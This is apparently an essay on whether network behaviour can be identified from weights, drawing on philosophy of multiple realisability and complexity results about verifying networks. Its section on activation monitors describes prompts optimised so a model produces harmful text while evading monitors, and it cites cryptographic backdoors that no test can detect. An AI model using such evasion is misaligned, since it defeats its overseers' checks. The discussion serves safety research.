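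$$\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoking}) = \Pr(\text{cancer} \mid A_1)\Pr(A_1 \mid \text{smoking}) + \Pr(\text{cancer} \mid A_2)\Pr(A_2 \mid \text{smoking})$$

If one ingredient is more dangerous than the other, a doctor who knows which one a patient inhaled can estimate that patient's risk more accurately than by using the average. The same could be true of networks. Suppose that half of all sycophantic models flatter users through a mechanism that retraining removes 90 per cent of the time, and the other half through one that it removes 10 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that the models are sycophantic will predict a 50 per cent success rate, which is correct for the group but wrong for each model in it. So it can be useful to know which part of the list a network falls under, even if nobody could read the whole list.

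### Money and the word "or"

Fodor's argument in *Special Sciences* (1974) is about laws rather than single events. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. People exchange money by handing over shell beads or dollar bills, or by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive". Fodor holds that laws connect natural kinds, and that the kinds of a science are whatever its laws mention. He admits that this is circular and supports it with examples. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but he denies that it is also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

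Fodor allows that an immortal "econophysicist", looking back at the end of history, might find a physical predicate true of all monetary exchanges and nothing else. He objects that only brute enumeration could show that the predicate fitted, that it would almost certainly not name a natural kind, and that it would be even less likely to fit every exchange that could have happened but never did. The third objection doesn't apply to the disjunctive correlate of a network's behaviour, because it lists every weight setting the architecture allows that produces the behaviour. The other two do apply, since the list is made by enumeration and its items may have nothing in common except the behaviour.

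In reply, Sober sets out the derivation that Fodor refuses to count as an explanation. Let $P$ and $Q$ be higher-level properties, and let the $A$s and $B$s be the lower-level properties that realise them.

1. Whatever has $A_1$ comes to have $B_1$, whatever has $A_2$ comes to have $B_2$, and so on up to $n$.
2. So whatever has $A_1$ or $A_2$ or … or $A_n$ comes to have $B_1$ or $B_2$ or … or $B_n$.
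3. A thing has $P$ exactly when it has one of the $A$s, and $Q$ exactly when it has one of the $B$s.
4. So whatever has $P$ comes to have $Q$.

Sober says that reading this leaves him less mystified, however many times it contains "or". He adds that respectable laws contain hidden disjunctions. For example, "water boils above 100 °C" means that water boils if it is at 101 °C, or at 102 °C, and so on. Fodor's defenders can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the $A$s may have nothing in common. Sober grants the difference but doesn't see why it prevents a disjunction from being a law.

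The small unit provides a test. A setting is silent if the unit never outputs 1 with it. The claim to explain is that lowering the bias never makes a silent unit output 1. Of the twelve silent settings, eight already have the lowest bias allowed. The other four have a bias of 0, and lowering it to −1 turns each into another silent setting on the list. This proof by "or" shows why the claim is true. The inequality proves the same claim in one line, since lowering the bias lowers the largest possible sum. With 100 inputs, the proof by "or" would have 2<sup>100</sup> cases, too many for anyone to work through, while the proof from the inequality would be no longer than before. Sober seems right that both would be explanations.

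### Jade

Kim's reason for distrusting disjunctions doesn't depend on their length. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists examined millions of pieces of green jade and then discovered that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they couldn't infer that the next piece of jade will be green. If any disjunction could be used in induction, observations of one kind of thing would support conclusions about anything joined to it by "or". Kim does accept some disjunctions, such as "African or non-African emerald", which is a good kind because emeralds are alike wherever they are found.

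Both sorts of disjunction occur among weight settings. Swapping the two middle neurons of the nine-weight network, along with all their weights, gives a different setting that does the same arithmetic. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be arranged in 1,000! orders, a number with 2,568 digits, so much of the length of a typical disjunctive correlate comes from duplicates, which are like the emeralds.

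The small unit also has a case like jade. If the bias of each of the twelve silent settings is raised by 1, only four stay silent, those that had a bias of −1 and no positive weight. A researcher who had studied just those four would conclude that silent units stay silent when the bias goes up by 1, and would be wrong about the other eight. Testing outputs before the change could not have revealed the difference, because all twelve settings compute the same function. Conclusions that follow from the outputs alone hold for all twelve. For example, an alarm wired to ring at an output of 1 will not ring for any of them. But conclusions about what happens when somebody changes the weights may not hold for all twelve. Developers draw conclusions of that kind whenever they expect the further training that removed sycophancy from one model to remove it from the next.

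Kim turns this argument against Fodor. If pain is equivalent to a disjunction too varied for science to generalise about, science should not be able to generalise about pain either. Studies of humans might firmly establish that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans, yet give no reason to expect the same of Martians with different brains. Psychology would then split into a separate science for each type of structure. If Kim is right, "sycophantic" may be as poor a basis for induction as the list of weight settings that make a network sycophantic, and a better description of the weights would not help.

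In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion, and Sober offers a counterexample from biology. Organisms can be fit in many physically different ways, yet biologists have well-confirmed models of evolution stated only in terms of fitness. So induction over a property with many physical realisations can succeed, but someone has to show that the realisations are alike in the respect that matters.

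How different the realisers are is a question of fact, and first impressions can be wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see to some extent, which looked like a clear case of one ability with two realisers. Sceptics replied that the animals saw much worse than normal ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

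### Short, general and cheap to check

Van Benthem thinks that people who dislike reduction needn't worry that a very long definition would do away with the higher level. If the definition is too unwieldy for bounded agents to use, the reduction is harmless, because it constrains us only if we or others can "grasp and manipulate" the dependence. He therefore suggests looking for stricter bounds on the complexity of the definitions that Beth's theorem yields. But a definition that nobody can use doesn't help someone inspecting a network. A program could count among the "others", since it can work with a billion terms, which no person could read. But even a program can't work with the 6.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> items on the list for a 100-input unit.

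Sober notes that later opponents of reduction shifted their argument from what the lower level can explain to what it can describe. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, "each is a pineapple or a prime number" is not a serious answer. On this view, a higher-level predicate captures a pattern that a list of lower-level descriptions joined by "or" does not.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than a list of every element, whether or not anybody has thought of it. The description may contain some errors if it is efficient enough. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some shapes formed by the cells, called gliders, move across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders instead of individual cells can predict far ahead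 with very little work, but may be wrong when a glider runs into something.

If efficiency meant only being short, nearly every behaviour would pass. "No input makes the unit output 1", together with the formula for the unit, takes two lines and picks out the same settings as the list of 6.6 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Any exactly defined behaviour has a correlate like this, but using it means running the network on every input in the range, which takes 2<sup>100</sup> runs for 100 binary inputs. An inspector needs a correlate that saves computation as well as words, as tracking gliders does.

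A list can also fail in the opposite way, by being quick to search but too long to store. No storage could hold the full list here, but if it could be stored in order, looking up a unit would take only about 106 comparisons, because each comparison halves the part left to search.

A useful correlate therefore has to be short enough to write down and take less computation to check than running every input. It also has to hold for networks that nobody had examined when it was devised. Here is how four candidate conditions for "never outputs 1" compare for a unit with 100 inputs.

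| Condition | Length | Units for which it is correct | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit is on the list of all silent settings | 6.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> items | all whose numbers are −1, 0 or 1 | about 106 comparisons, if anyone could store the list |
| The unit is on the list of silent units tested so far | a few items | those already tested | a few comparisons |
| No input makes the unit output 1 | one sentence | all | up to 2<sup>100</sup> runs |
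| The bias plus all the positive weights is at most 0 | 101 terms | all | at most 100 additions |

The inequality alone has no weak column, but that shortcut works only for a single unit.

### Variables that make the weights unnecessary

Some writers on complex systems ask for more than a good test. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews what AI researchers have meant by "emergent" abilities. They often mean a sudden jump in a test score as models grow. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. A later study found that some such jumps become gradual improvements when success is measured on a more continuous scale, though others have questioned how general that finding is. Researchers also use the word for abilities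 that nobody explicitly trained a model to have.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergence" for cases in which someone has identified coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour and screen off the weights and activations. Fluid dynamics is their model. To predict how water flows, an engineer uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure and can ignore the position of each molecule. In terms of probability, variables screen off the weights if

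$$\Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{variables and weights}) = \Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{variables})$$

A variable can replace the weights for one behaviour but not for another. In the small unit, the largest possible sum fully determines whether the unit ever outputs 1, but not on how many inputs it does so. The settings (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) both have a largest sum of 1, but the first outputs 1 on all four inputs and the second on only one.

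The most promising case that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contain a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call this emergence because another study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics" and they find only weak evidence that the model relies on it to predict legal moves.

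Sober's work suggests that perfect screening off will be rare. If two realisers of a property give different probabilities to some outcome, knowing which one is present improves the prediction. He concludes that multiple realisability "all but guarantees" that higher-level sciences are incomplete in this way. The requirement is more reasonable if it allows approximation, and Krakauer and colleagues accept economic theories that are effective but imperfect. An inspector may need less, since a short, easily run test for one dangerous behaviour would be valuable even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

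### Many activations, one set of weights

Some AI safety researchers argue that computations inside a single network are multiply realisable too, and that breaking networks into causal components will therefore be of limited use for safety. They rely on two experiments. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that read a language model's activations for signs of harmful output. They optimised additions to the prompt to make the model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of the attacks, which still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The team then repeatedly retrained a monitor on all the attacks so far and attacked it again, and the model's activations escaped detection more than 70 times. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers from Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, while it recalled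 facts. Other parts of the network typically restored about 70 per cent of the original output.

The monitoring experiment provides limited evidence about weights, because Bailey and colleagues changed the inputs and left the model's weights alone. They showed that many patterns of activation can accompany harmful output, but the same weights made all those patterns possible. If anything, this is a reason to look for the behaviour in the weights.

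The layer experiment bears directly on weights, because removing a layer changes them. It suggests that even a single model's correlate may need an "or": the model recalls the fact if this layer supplies it or if other layers compensate for its loss. Kim had already allowed for alternative mechanisms within one system and accepted that its physical correlate might then be a disjunction, which is easy to write down if it has only two or three parts.

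McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (a different McGrath), give a more general reply. They accept that multiple realisability prevents anyone from identifying a psychological type with a physical one, but deny that it makes studying a particular realiser pointless. Chess players can use carved pieces, coconuts in the sand or icons on a screen, so size and shape don't make a piece a pawn. Yet if the pieces in the front row all look the same, a spectator who doesn't know the rules has good evidence that they move in the same way. This is still good evidence in sets where those pieces look alike, even though coconuts might not provide it.

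This is a convincing account of how researchers discover things. It is less reassuring to an inspector, because nobody carves chess pieces to mislead spectators, whereas Bailey and colleagues optimised their attacks to mislead the monitors. A clue found in one network can suggest what to look for in the next, but it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### One correlate per model

Kim's own remedy is to stop looking for a single correlate of pain and look for one in each species. For a species $S$, a mental state $M$ and a physical state $P$, the claim becomes

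$$S \rightarrow (M \leftrightarrow P)$$

Within the species, $P$ is both necessary and sufficient for $M$. Kim requires both because anyone designing a system with mental states would have to control when those states are absent as well as when they are present. One objection is that brains differ between people and change with age and injury. Kim replies that people are probably similar enough for research on human brains to be rewarding, though less alike than cars of one Chevrolet model. Copies of a language model are more alike than any two cars. Whatever an auditor learns about the weights of one copy is true of all of them, so one correlate per model may be enough.

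If $S$ is narrowed too far, the correlate becomes trivial. If $S$ contains only one setting of the weights, the network either has the behaviour or lacks it. A condition that always holds is a perfect correlate in the first case, and a condition that never holds is one in the second. The auditor's whole job is to find out which case is the actual one. Kim's animals do not raise this problem, because an animal is in pain at some times and not at others, whereas whether a network ever gives away a password does not change over time if its weights are fixed.

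So $S$ has to include some variation, such as a model together with every version that customers could make from it by further training. If the small unit's weights are fixed at 1 and −1 and only its bias varies, the unit is silent if and only if its bias is −1. If the weights are −1 and −1 instead, it is silent if and only if its bias is at most 0. Both conditions are short and quick to check, but each works only for the family of units with those weights. For example, the test "bias at most 0" would wrongly classify (1, −1, 0) as silent.

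Ned Block objected that reducing pain separately for each species leaves out what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim answers that these pains share a pattern of causes and effects. In networks, the counterpart of that pattern is the behaviour itself, which an auditor of a single model can take as given. A regulator who wants one test of the weights for every company's models needs more than shared behaviour. Sober similarly says that if psychology has explanations that mention pain in general, a reduction of human pain does not reduce those explanations.

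Local correlates also have to be useful enough to justify the work of finding them. Kim concedes that structures might be so finely divided, with so few individuals in each, that studying any one of them would not be worthwhile. If a model has millions of users, a correlate that applies only to that model could still be worth a great deal of work. For a version that one company has trained further for its own staff, a separate correlate probably would not be worth the work, unless the condition that auditors found in the original model still holds after the extra training.

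## What complexity theory proves about checking behaviour from weights

An auditor with one model, one exactly defined behaviour and unlimited time can check for the behaviour without a short correlate, by running the network on every permitted input. If inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and every run ends, so this always finishes with the right answer. Computer scientists call a question decidable when some program answers it correctly in every case. Complexity theory is the study of how much time or memory such a program needs, and its results are much less encouraging.

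### The price of trying every input

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the auditor's machines manage a million forward passes a second.

| Longest prompt | Number of prompts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 billion years |
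| 10 tokens | 9.8 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> years |

Each extra token multiplies the work by 50,000, so machines 50,000 times as fast would let the auditor check prompts only one token longer.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that ReLU networks allow a more efficient search. On any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off (giving zero), and once an auditor fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. The nine-weight network described earlier has two ReLU neurons, so it has four cases. Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 2.

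| Top neuron | Bottom neuron | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 10.5$x_1$ − 14$x_2$ + 3.5 | 24.5, at (2, 0) |
| on | off | 10$x_1$ − 15$x_2$ + 4 | 14, at (1, 0) |
| off | on | 0.5$x_1$ + $x_2$ − 1.5 | 1.5, at (2, 2) |
| off | off | −1 | −1 |

A linear formula reaches its largest value at a corner of the region where it applies, so each row takes only a short calculation. Together the rows prove that, rounding aside, the output never exceeds 24.5 for any of the infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 2. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, so 300 neurons could require 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

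### Rice's theorem and the systems it covers

Some writers claim that no program, however long it runs, could check an AI system's behaviour. They rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory and time. A property of a program's input-output behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for every non-trivial property, no single program can correctly determine whether each program has it.

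No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs a given password. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program $M$ and input $i$, whether $M$ eventually stops on $i$. Suppose a perfect password checker existed. Given any $M$ and $i$, one could write a new program that runs $M$ on $i$ without outputting anything and then, if $M$ stops, outputs the password. The new program outputs the password if and only if $M$ stops on $i$, so running the checker on it would determine whether $M$ stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

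A network with a fixed number of layers cannot serve as the new program, because it cannot run $M$ for as long as $M$ takes. Melo and colleagues first treat an AI model as an arbitrary program and conclude from Rice's theorem that its alignment is undecidable. Later they observe that a feed-forward network always finishes after a fixed amount of computation, so running it on all 2<sup>$L$</sup> possible inputs of $L$ bits settles whether it is aligned. The two claims are consistent because they concern different classes of system, but quoting only the first makes the theorem sound more relevant to real networks than it is.

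Loops can make a network's behaviour undecidable. A language model produces text by running repeatedly, adding one token each time, until it outputs a token that means "stop". It might never do so, so developers cap the number of steps, which makes its behaviour decidable again. An agent program that keeps calling the model can bring the undecidability back. Even then, a computer with $m$ bits of memory has only 2<sup>$m$</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Melo and colleagues accept this but reply that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking. That is a fair objection about computing resources, which Rice's theorem does not address.

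Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness makes only one fixed system decidable at a time, so a certificate for today's system would not cover whatever the system turns itself into. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that, roughly, no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. It holds only if the system's size has no limit. A system that changes only its own weights can reach only the 2<sup>16$n$</sup> settings of its architecture, and a program could in principle check every one of them.

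Rice's theorem applies to idealised transformers that, unlike real models, can write unlimited intermediate steps before they answer. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), these transformers can simulate any Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) concerns the type of attention used in real language models.

### ReLU networks and NP-completeness

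For real networks, the obstacle is time. Complexity theorists usually count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of reasonable length that a program can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that no NP-complete problem has a fast method.

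Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that falls within given linear limits and produces an output meeting a given linear condition. Großmann notes that even simple properties are this hard to check.

When the inputs are bits, the reason is easy to see. For $a$ and $b$ equal to 0 or 1, a network can compute

$$\text{not } a = 1 - a, \qquad a \text{ and } b = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

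Chaining these two operations turns any logical formula into a ReLU network that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. A fast way to check whether such a network ever outputs 1 would therefore also be a fast way to check whether a formula has a solution, which is the original NP-complete problem. The inequality is a fast test for a single neuron, but unless P = NP, no equally fast test works for all networks with more layers.

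If some prompt makes a network output a password, an auditor can use that prompt as a certificate that the network is unsafe, and anyone can check it with one run, but there may be no comparable certificate for a network that never outputs the password. Deciding whether a network is safe in this sense is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. If every safe network also had a short, quickly checkable proof of its safety, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

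### Transformers that count

Checking transformers can be far harder if the text may have any length. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. At each position, an attention layer compares that position with the others and copies information only from the one with the highest score, whereas the softmax attention in real models takes a weighted average. The results hold even when every number has a fixed number of bits.

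Bergsträßer and colleagues analyse two problems about transformers and prove that both are EXPSPACE-complete. The emptiness problem is whether a transformer rejects every string. If accepting a string means giving away a password, this is the problem of checking that no text makes the transformer give it away. The equivalence problem is whether two transformers accept the same strings, which might matter after compressing a model. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. Neither problem has a fast method, and unlike the corresponding claim about ReLU networks, this does not depend on P ≠ NP. Under standard assumptions, the time needed grows doubly exponentially, like $2^{2^n}$.

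The proof uses transformers that accept only complete binary counts. With four bits, such a string begins 0000a#0001b#0010c# and continues up to 1111, with one of the letters a, b or c after each number. At each #, an attention layer attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. There are 16 blocks of six symbols, so the shortest accepted string has 96 symbols. Adding a bit makes the transformer slightly larger but more than doubles the length of the shortest accepted string. With 20 bits, that string has 1,048,576 blocks and about 23 million symbols, and an auditor who tried only shorter strings would see all of them rejected.

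Attention can also look back to the latest block with the same number. If the count restarts at zero whenever it reaches its maximum, the string becomes a table with 2<sup>$N$</sup> columns, in which the transformer checks each cell against the one to its left and the one in the previous row. A row can then represent the whole memory of a small computer, and the next row the same memory one step later. Let that computer do nothing but count in binary, using 2<sup>$N$</sup> memory cells. The shortest accepted string then has at least

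$$2^{2^N}$$

rows, although the transformer's size grows only as a power of $N$. For $N$ = 10, the number of rows is at least 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>.

This limits how compactly a transformer's behaviour can be written in a more readable form. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, so it can be drawn as a flow chart. If an automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a longer route visits some state twice and the loop can be cut out. An automaton equivalent to the counting transformer therefore needs more than $2^{2^N}$ states. Formulas in linear temporal logic, which express conditions such as "every b comes straight after an a", can be more compact. Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent formula that is at most exponentially larger, but the counting transformers have no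 equivalent formula much smaller than that.

A faithful flow chart can therefore be enormously longer than the network's list of weights. The behaviour may still have a short description. For example, "accepts only a complete and correct count from 0 to 2<sup>$N$</sup> − 1" exactly describes the simpler transformers. The theorem compares particular formal languages, and Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the more compact ones are usually harder to analyse. An auditor can therefore be left choosing between a short description that takes a lot of computation to check and a simpler kind that is too long to write out.

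The result also depends on allowing text of unlimited length, and no context window holds a string with 10<sup>308</sup> rows. If the length of a prompt is limited to something comparable with the size of the network, a bad prompt is again a certificate that anyone can check with one run, so the search for one is back in NP. Small details of the architecture also matter. If attention can look only backwards and always settles ties in favour of the earliest position, deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one string is in NEXP, which is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates and checking times. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact fixed-precision softmax transformers are, and these are closer to deployed models.

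They also cite a result that shows how much depends on fixed precision. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that emptiness is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of tokens, provided that the precision may grow with the length of the text. Such a transformer can compare polynomials in the numbers of times that different tokens occur. One could build it to accept a text only if the letters a, b and c all occur and

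$$(\text{number of a's})^3 + (\text{number of b's})^3 = (\text{number of c's})^3$$

The transformer accepts no input, but proving this means proving a case of Fermat's last theorem. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so no program can solve the emptiness problem for these transformers. The problem becomes decidable if the number format is fixed and the input has a maximum length.

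### Finding the smallest circuit

Interpretability researchers who look for circuits usually aim for less than a proof about all inputs, and they prefer small circuits because these are easier to understand. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, even in plain feed-forward networks.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show that the difficulty of finding the smallest circuit depends on what "smallest" means. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs the XOR of its six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$. All the circuits below reproduce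 this output.

| Circuit | Type | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ to $v_5$ | quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable |
| $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ | locally minimal | removing any one component changes the output |
| $v_2$, $v_4$ | subset-minimal | removing any selection of components changes the output |
| $v_1$ | cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works |

The second circuit looks minimal, but it still works when $v_2$ and $v_3$ are removed together. In a network of 1,000 components, an auditor can find a quasi-minimal circuit with about ten tests of faithfulness, using a method that Hadad and colleagues credit to Adolfi and his co-authors. The auditor lines up the components, removes them from one end, and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of a million tests. The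 obvious search for the smallest circuit has 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates. If "faithful" means matching the network on every input in some range, each test is itself a verification problem.

### Agarwal's trilemma

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) combines several hardness results into a claim about alignment as a whole. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, general if it certifies every aligned system and covers every possible input, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three, and gives three proofs, each showing that two of the properties rule out the third.

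Those three conclusions are logically equivalent, so a valid proof of one establishes all three. The proof that soundness and generality rule out tractability is solid in outline. A procedure with both properties answers every verification question exactly, so by Katz and colleagues' theorem it cannot be fast unless P = NP. The other two proofs have serious gaps.

One of them needs two networks that give the same output on every input but differ in how aligned they are. Agarwal's evidence includes CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. Agents learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Such an agent behaves like one that heads for the coin on the training levels but not on the new ones, so the two do not give the same output on every input. Most of the other evidence has the same problem, since it concerns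 networks that match on training or test data. Agarwal also cites work on causal abstraction, which does cover networks with identical outputs and different internal workings, but then infers that these would respond differently to new conditions, which is impossible if they agree on every input. Agreement on training data therefore does not establish agreement on every input.

One could still say that such networks differ in alignment if alignment involved intentions or how a network responds to further training. But Agarwal's main theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so networks that give the same output for every input must be equally aligned. No measure of alignment can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as stated applies to none. The proof based on Katz's result still holds, because it uses only the second condition.

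In the remaining proof, Agarwal argues that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, so two networks could agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is true of a procedure that only runs the network, but an auditor can also read the weights. The inequality for the 100-input unit covers 2<sup>100</sup> inputs without any runs, and two networks that differ on some untested input must also differ in their weights.

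Agarwal's suggestions for what to give up are also not equally useful. Agarwal recommends limiting the range of inputs to make a sound check tractable, but Katz's result already holds for limited ranges, as Agarwal notes in the proof. Giving up certainty helps more. If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than three in a million prompts drawn in the same way. At a billion prompts a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures, and the tests give no protection against someone who chooses prompts deliberately.

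### Worst cases and trained networks

Großmann uses these theorems to argue that alignment is unsolvable in general, but grants that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. They imply nothing about how hard it is to check one fixed network, because the question has a single answer and a program that just prints "yes" or "no" can give it immediately. The theorems show hardness only for whole families of networks, and their proofs use artificial networks built to encode logical formulas or very large counters. Training might never produce networks like these.

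Some practical results support this hope. Hadad and colleagues used an existing verifier to certify circuits in small vision networks over continuous ranges of inputs, and other researchers have proved properties of particular trained networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might therefore be easier to check. But they judge that verification tools, after a decade of improvement on feed-forward networks, still largely cannot handle transformers.

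The hope that trained networks are easier to check than the worst case is weakest when someone wants the check to fail. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Any argument that trained networks are easier to check therefore depends on assumptions about who trained them and how.

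### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has tried to describe what an auditor could expect instead of a proof. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 11 per cent of its digits turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

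The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These are logic circuits (unlike the circuits of interpretability research) in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Inputs and outputs have $3n$ bits. Let $P$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of the 2<sup>$2n$</sup> inputs ending in $n$ zeros would have a chance of 2<sup>−$n$</sup> of breaking the property, so the chance that none does is about

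$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n$ = 10, this is about 1 in 10<sup>445</sup>. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, for an obvious reason.

The conjecture is that there is a fast program $V$, taking a circuit and a string of advice, that accepts every circuit with the property $P$ when given some advice of reasonable length, but rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice serves as an explanation of why the circuit has $P$. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. At 99 per cent, $V$ can accept some circuits that lack $P$, so it checks a strong argument rather than a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of having $P$. The center expects that $V$ would have to accept all such circuits for that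 reason alone, in which case an auditor relying on $V$ would be wrong about the 63 per cent that lack $P$.

If the conjecture is true, surprising behaviours of a network probably have explanations that a program could check, though people might not be able to read any of them. The conjecture does not guarantee that anyone could find these explanations. The center thinks the conjecture probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true, and says it might change its research direction if the conjecture were refuted.

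The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. Given a good explanation of a network, an algorithm should be able to reason from the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The center has not formally defined that kind of reasoning. The potential gain is largest for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, random testing needs about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see it once. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them. In a stronger version of the proposal, finding the explanation should take no longer, up to a constant factor, than training the network did.

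By late 2025, the center had experiments and a proof sketch for networks with random weights, and partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Both kinds of network are far simpler than language models. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique, argues that some phenomena inside a network cannot and should not be explained, and that these must somehow be distinguished from the ones that matter. A researcher who had returned to the center replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer and more falsifiable answers to most such questions.

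In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, the center's executive director writes that the first half of the programme, the claim that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is "very likely to be true". The director gives odds of "less than 50-50" to the second half, the claim that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. The director sees about a 10 per cent chance that the center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, the center will find out within six to twelve months.

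## Proofs and experiments on whether an explanation is unique

The explanations that the Alignment Research Center hopes to find may not be unique. Different weights can compute the same function, so a condition that mentions particular weights may not apply to other networks that behave identically. Several explanations can also fit the same weights, and finding one of them may not settle how the network works.

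### Reordering and rescaling neurons

In the nine-weight network described earlier, the top middle neuron has incoming weights 2 and −3, bias 1 and outgoing weight 5. The bottom one has incoming weights 1 and 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 0.5. The two can trade places, with their weights and biases, without changing the arithmetic. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orders. One can reorder each layer separately, so three layers of ten neurons have (10!)<sup>3</sup>, or about 4.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, arrangements that compute the same function.

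ReLU allows another change. For any positive number $c$,

$$\max(0, cz) = c\,\max(0, z)$$

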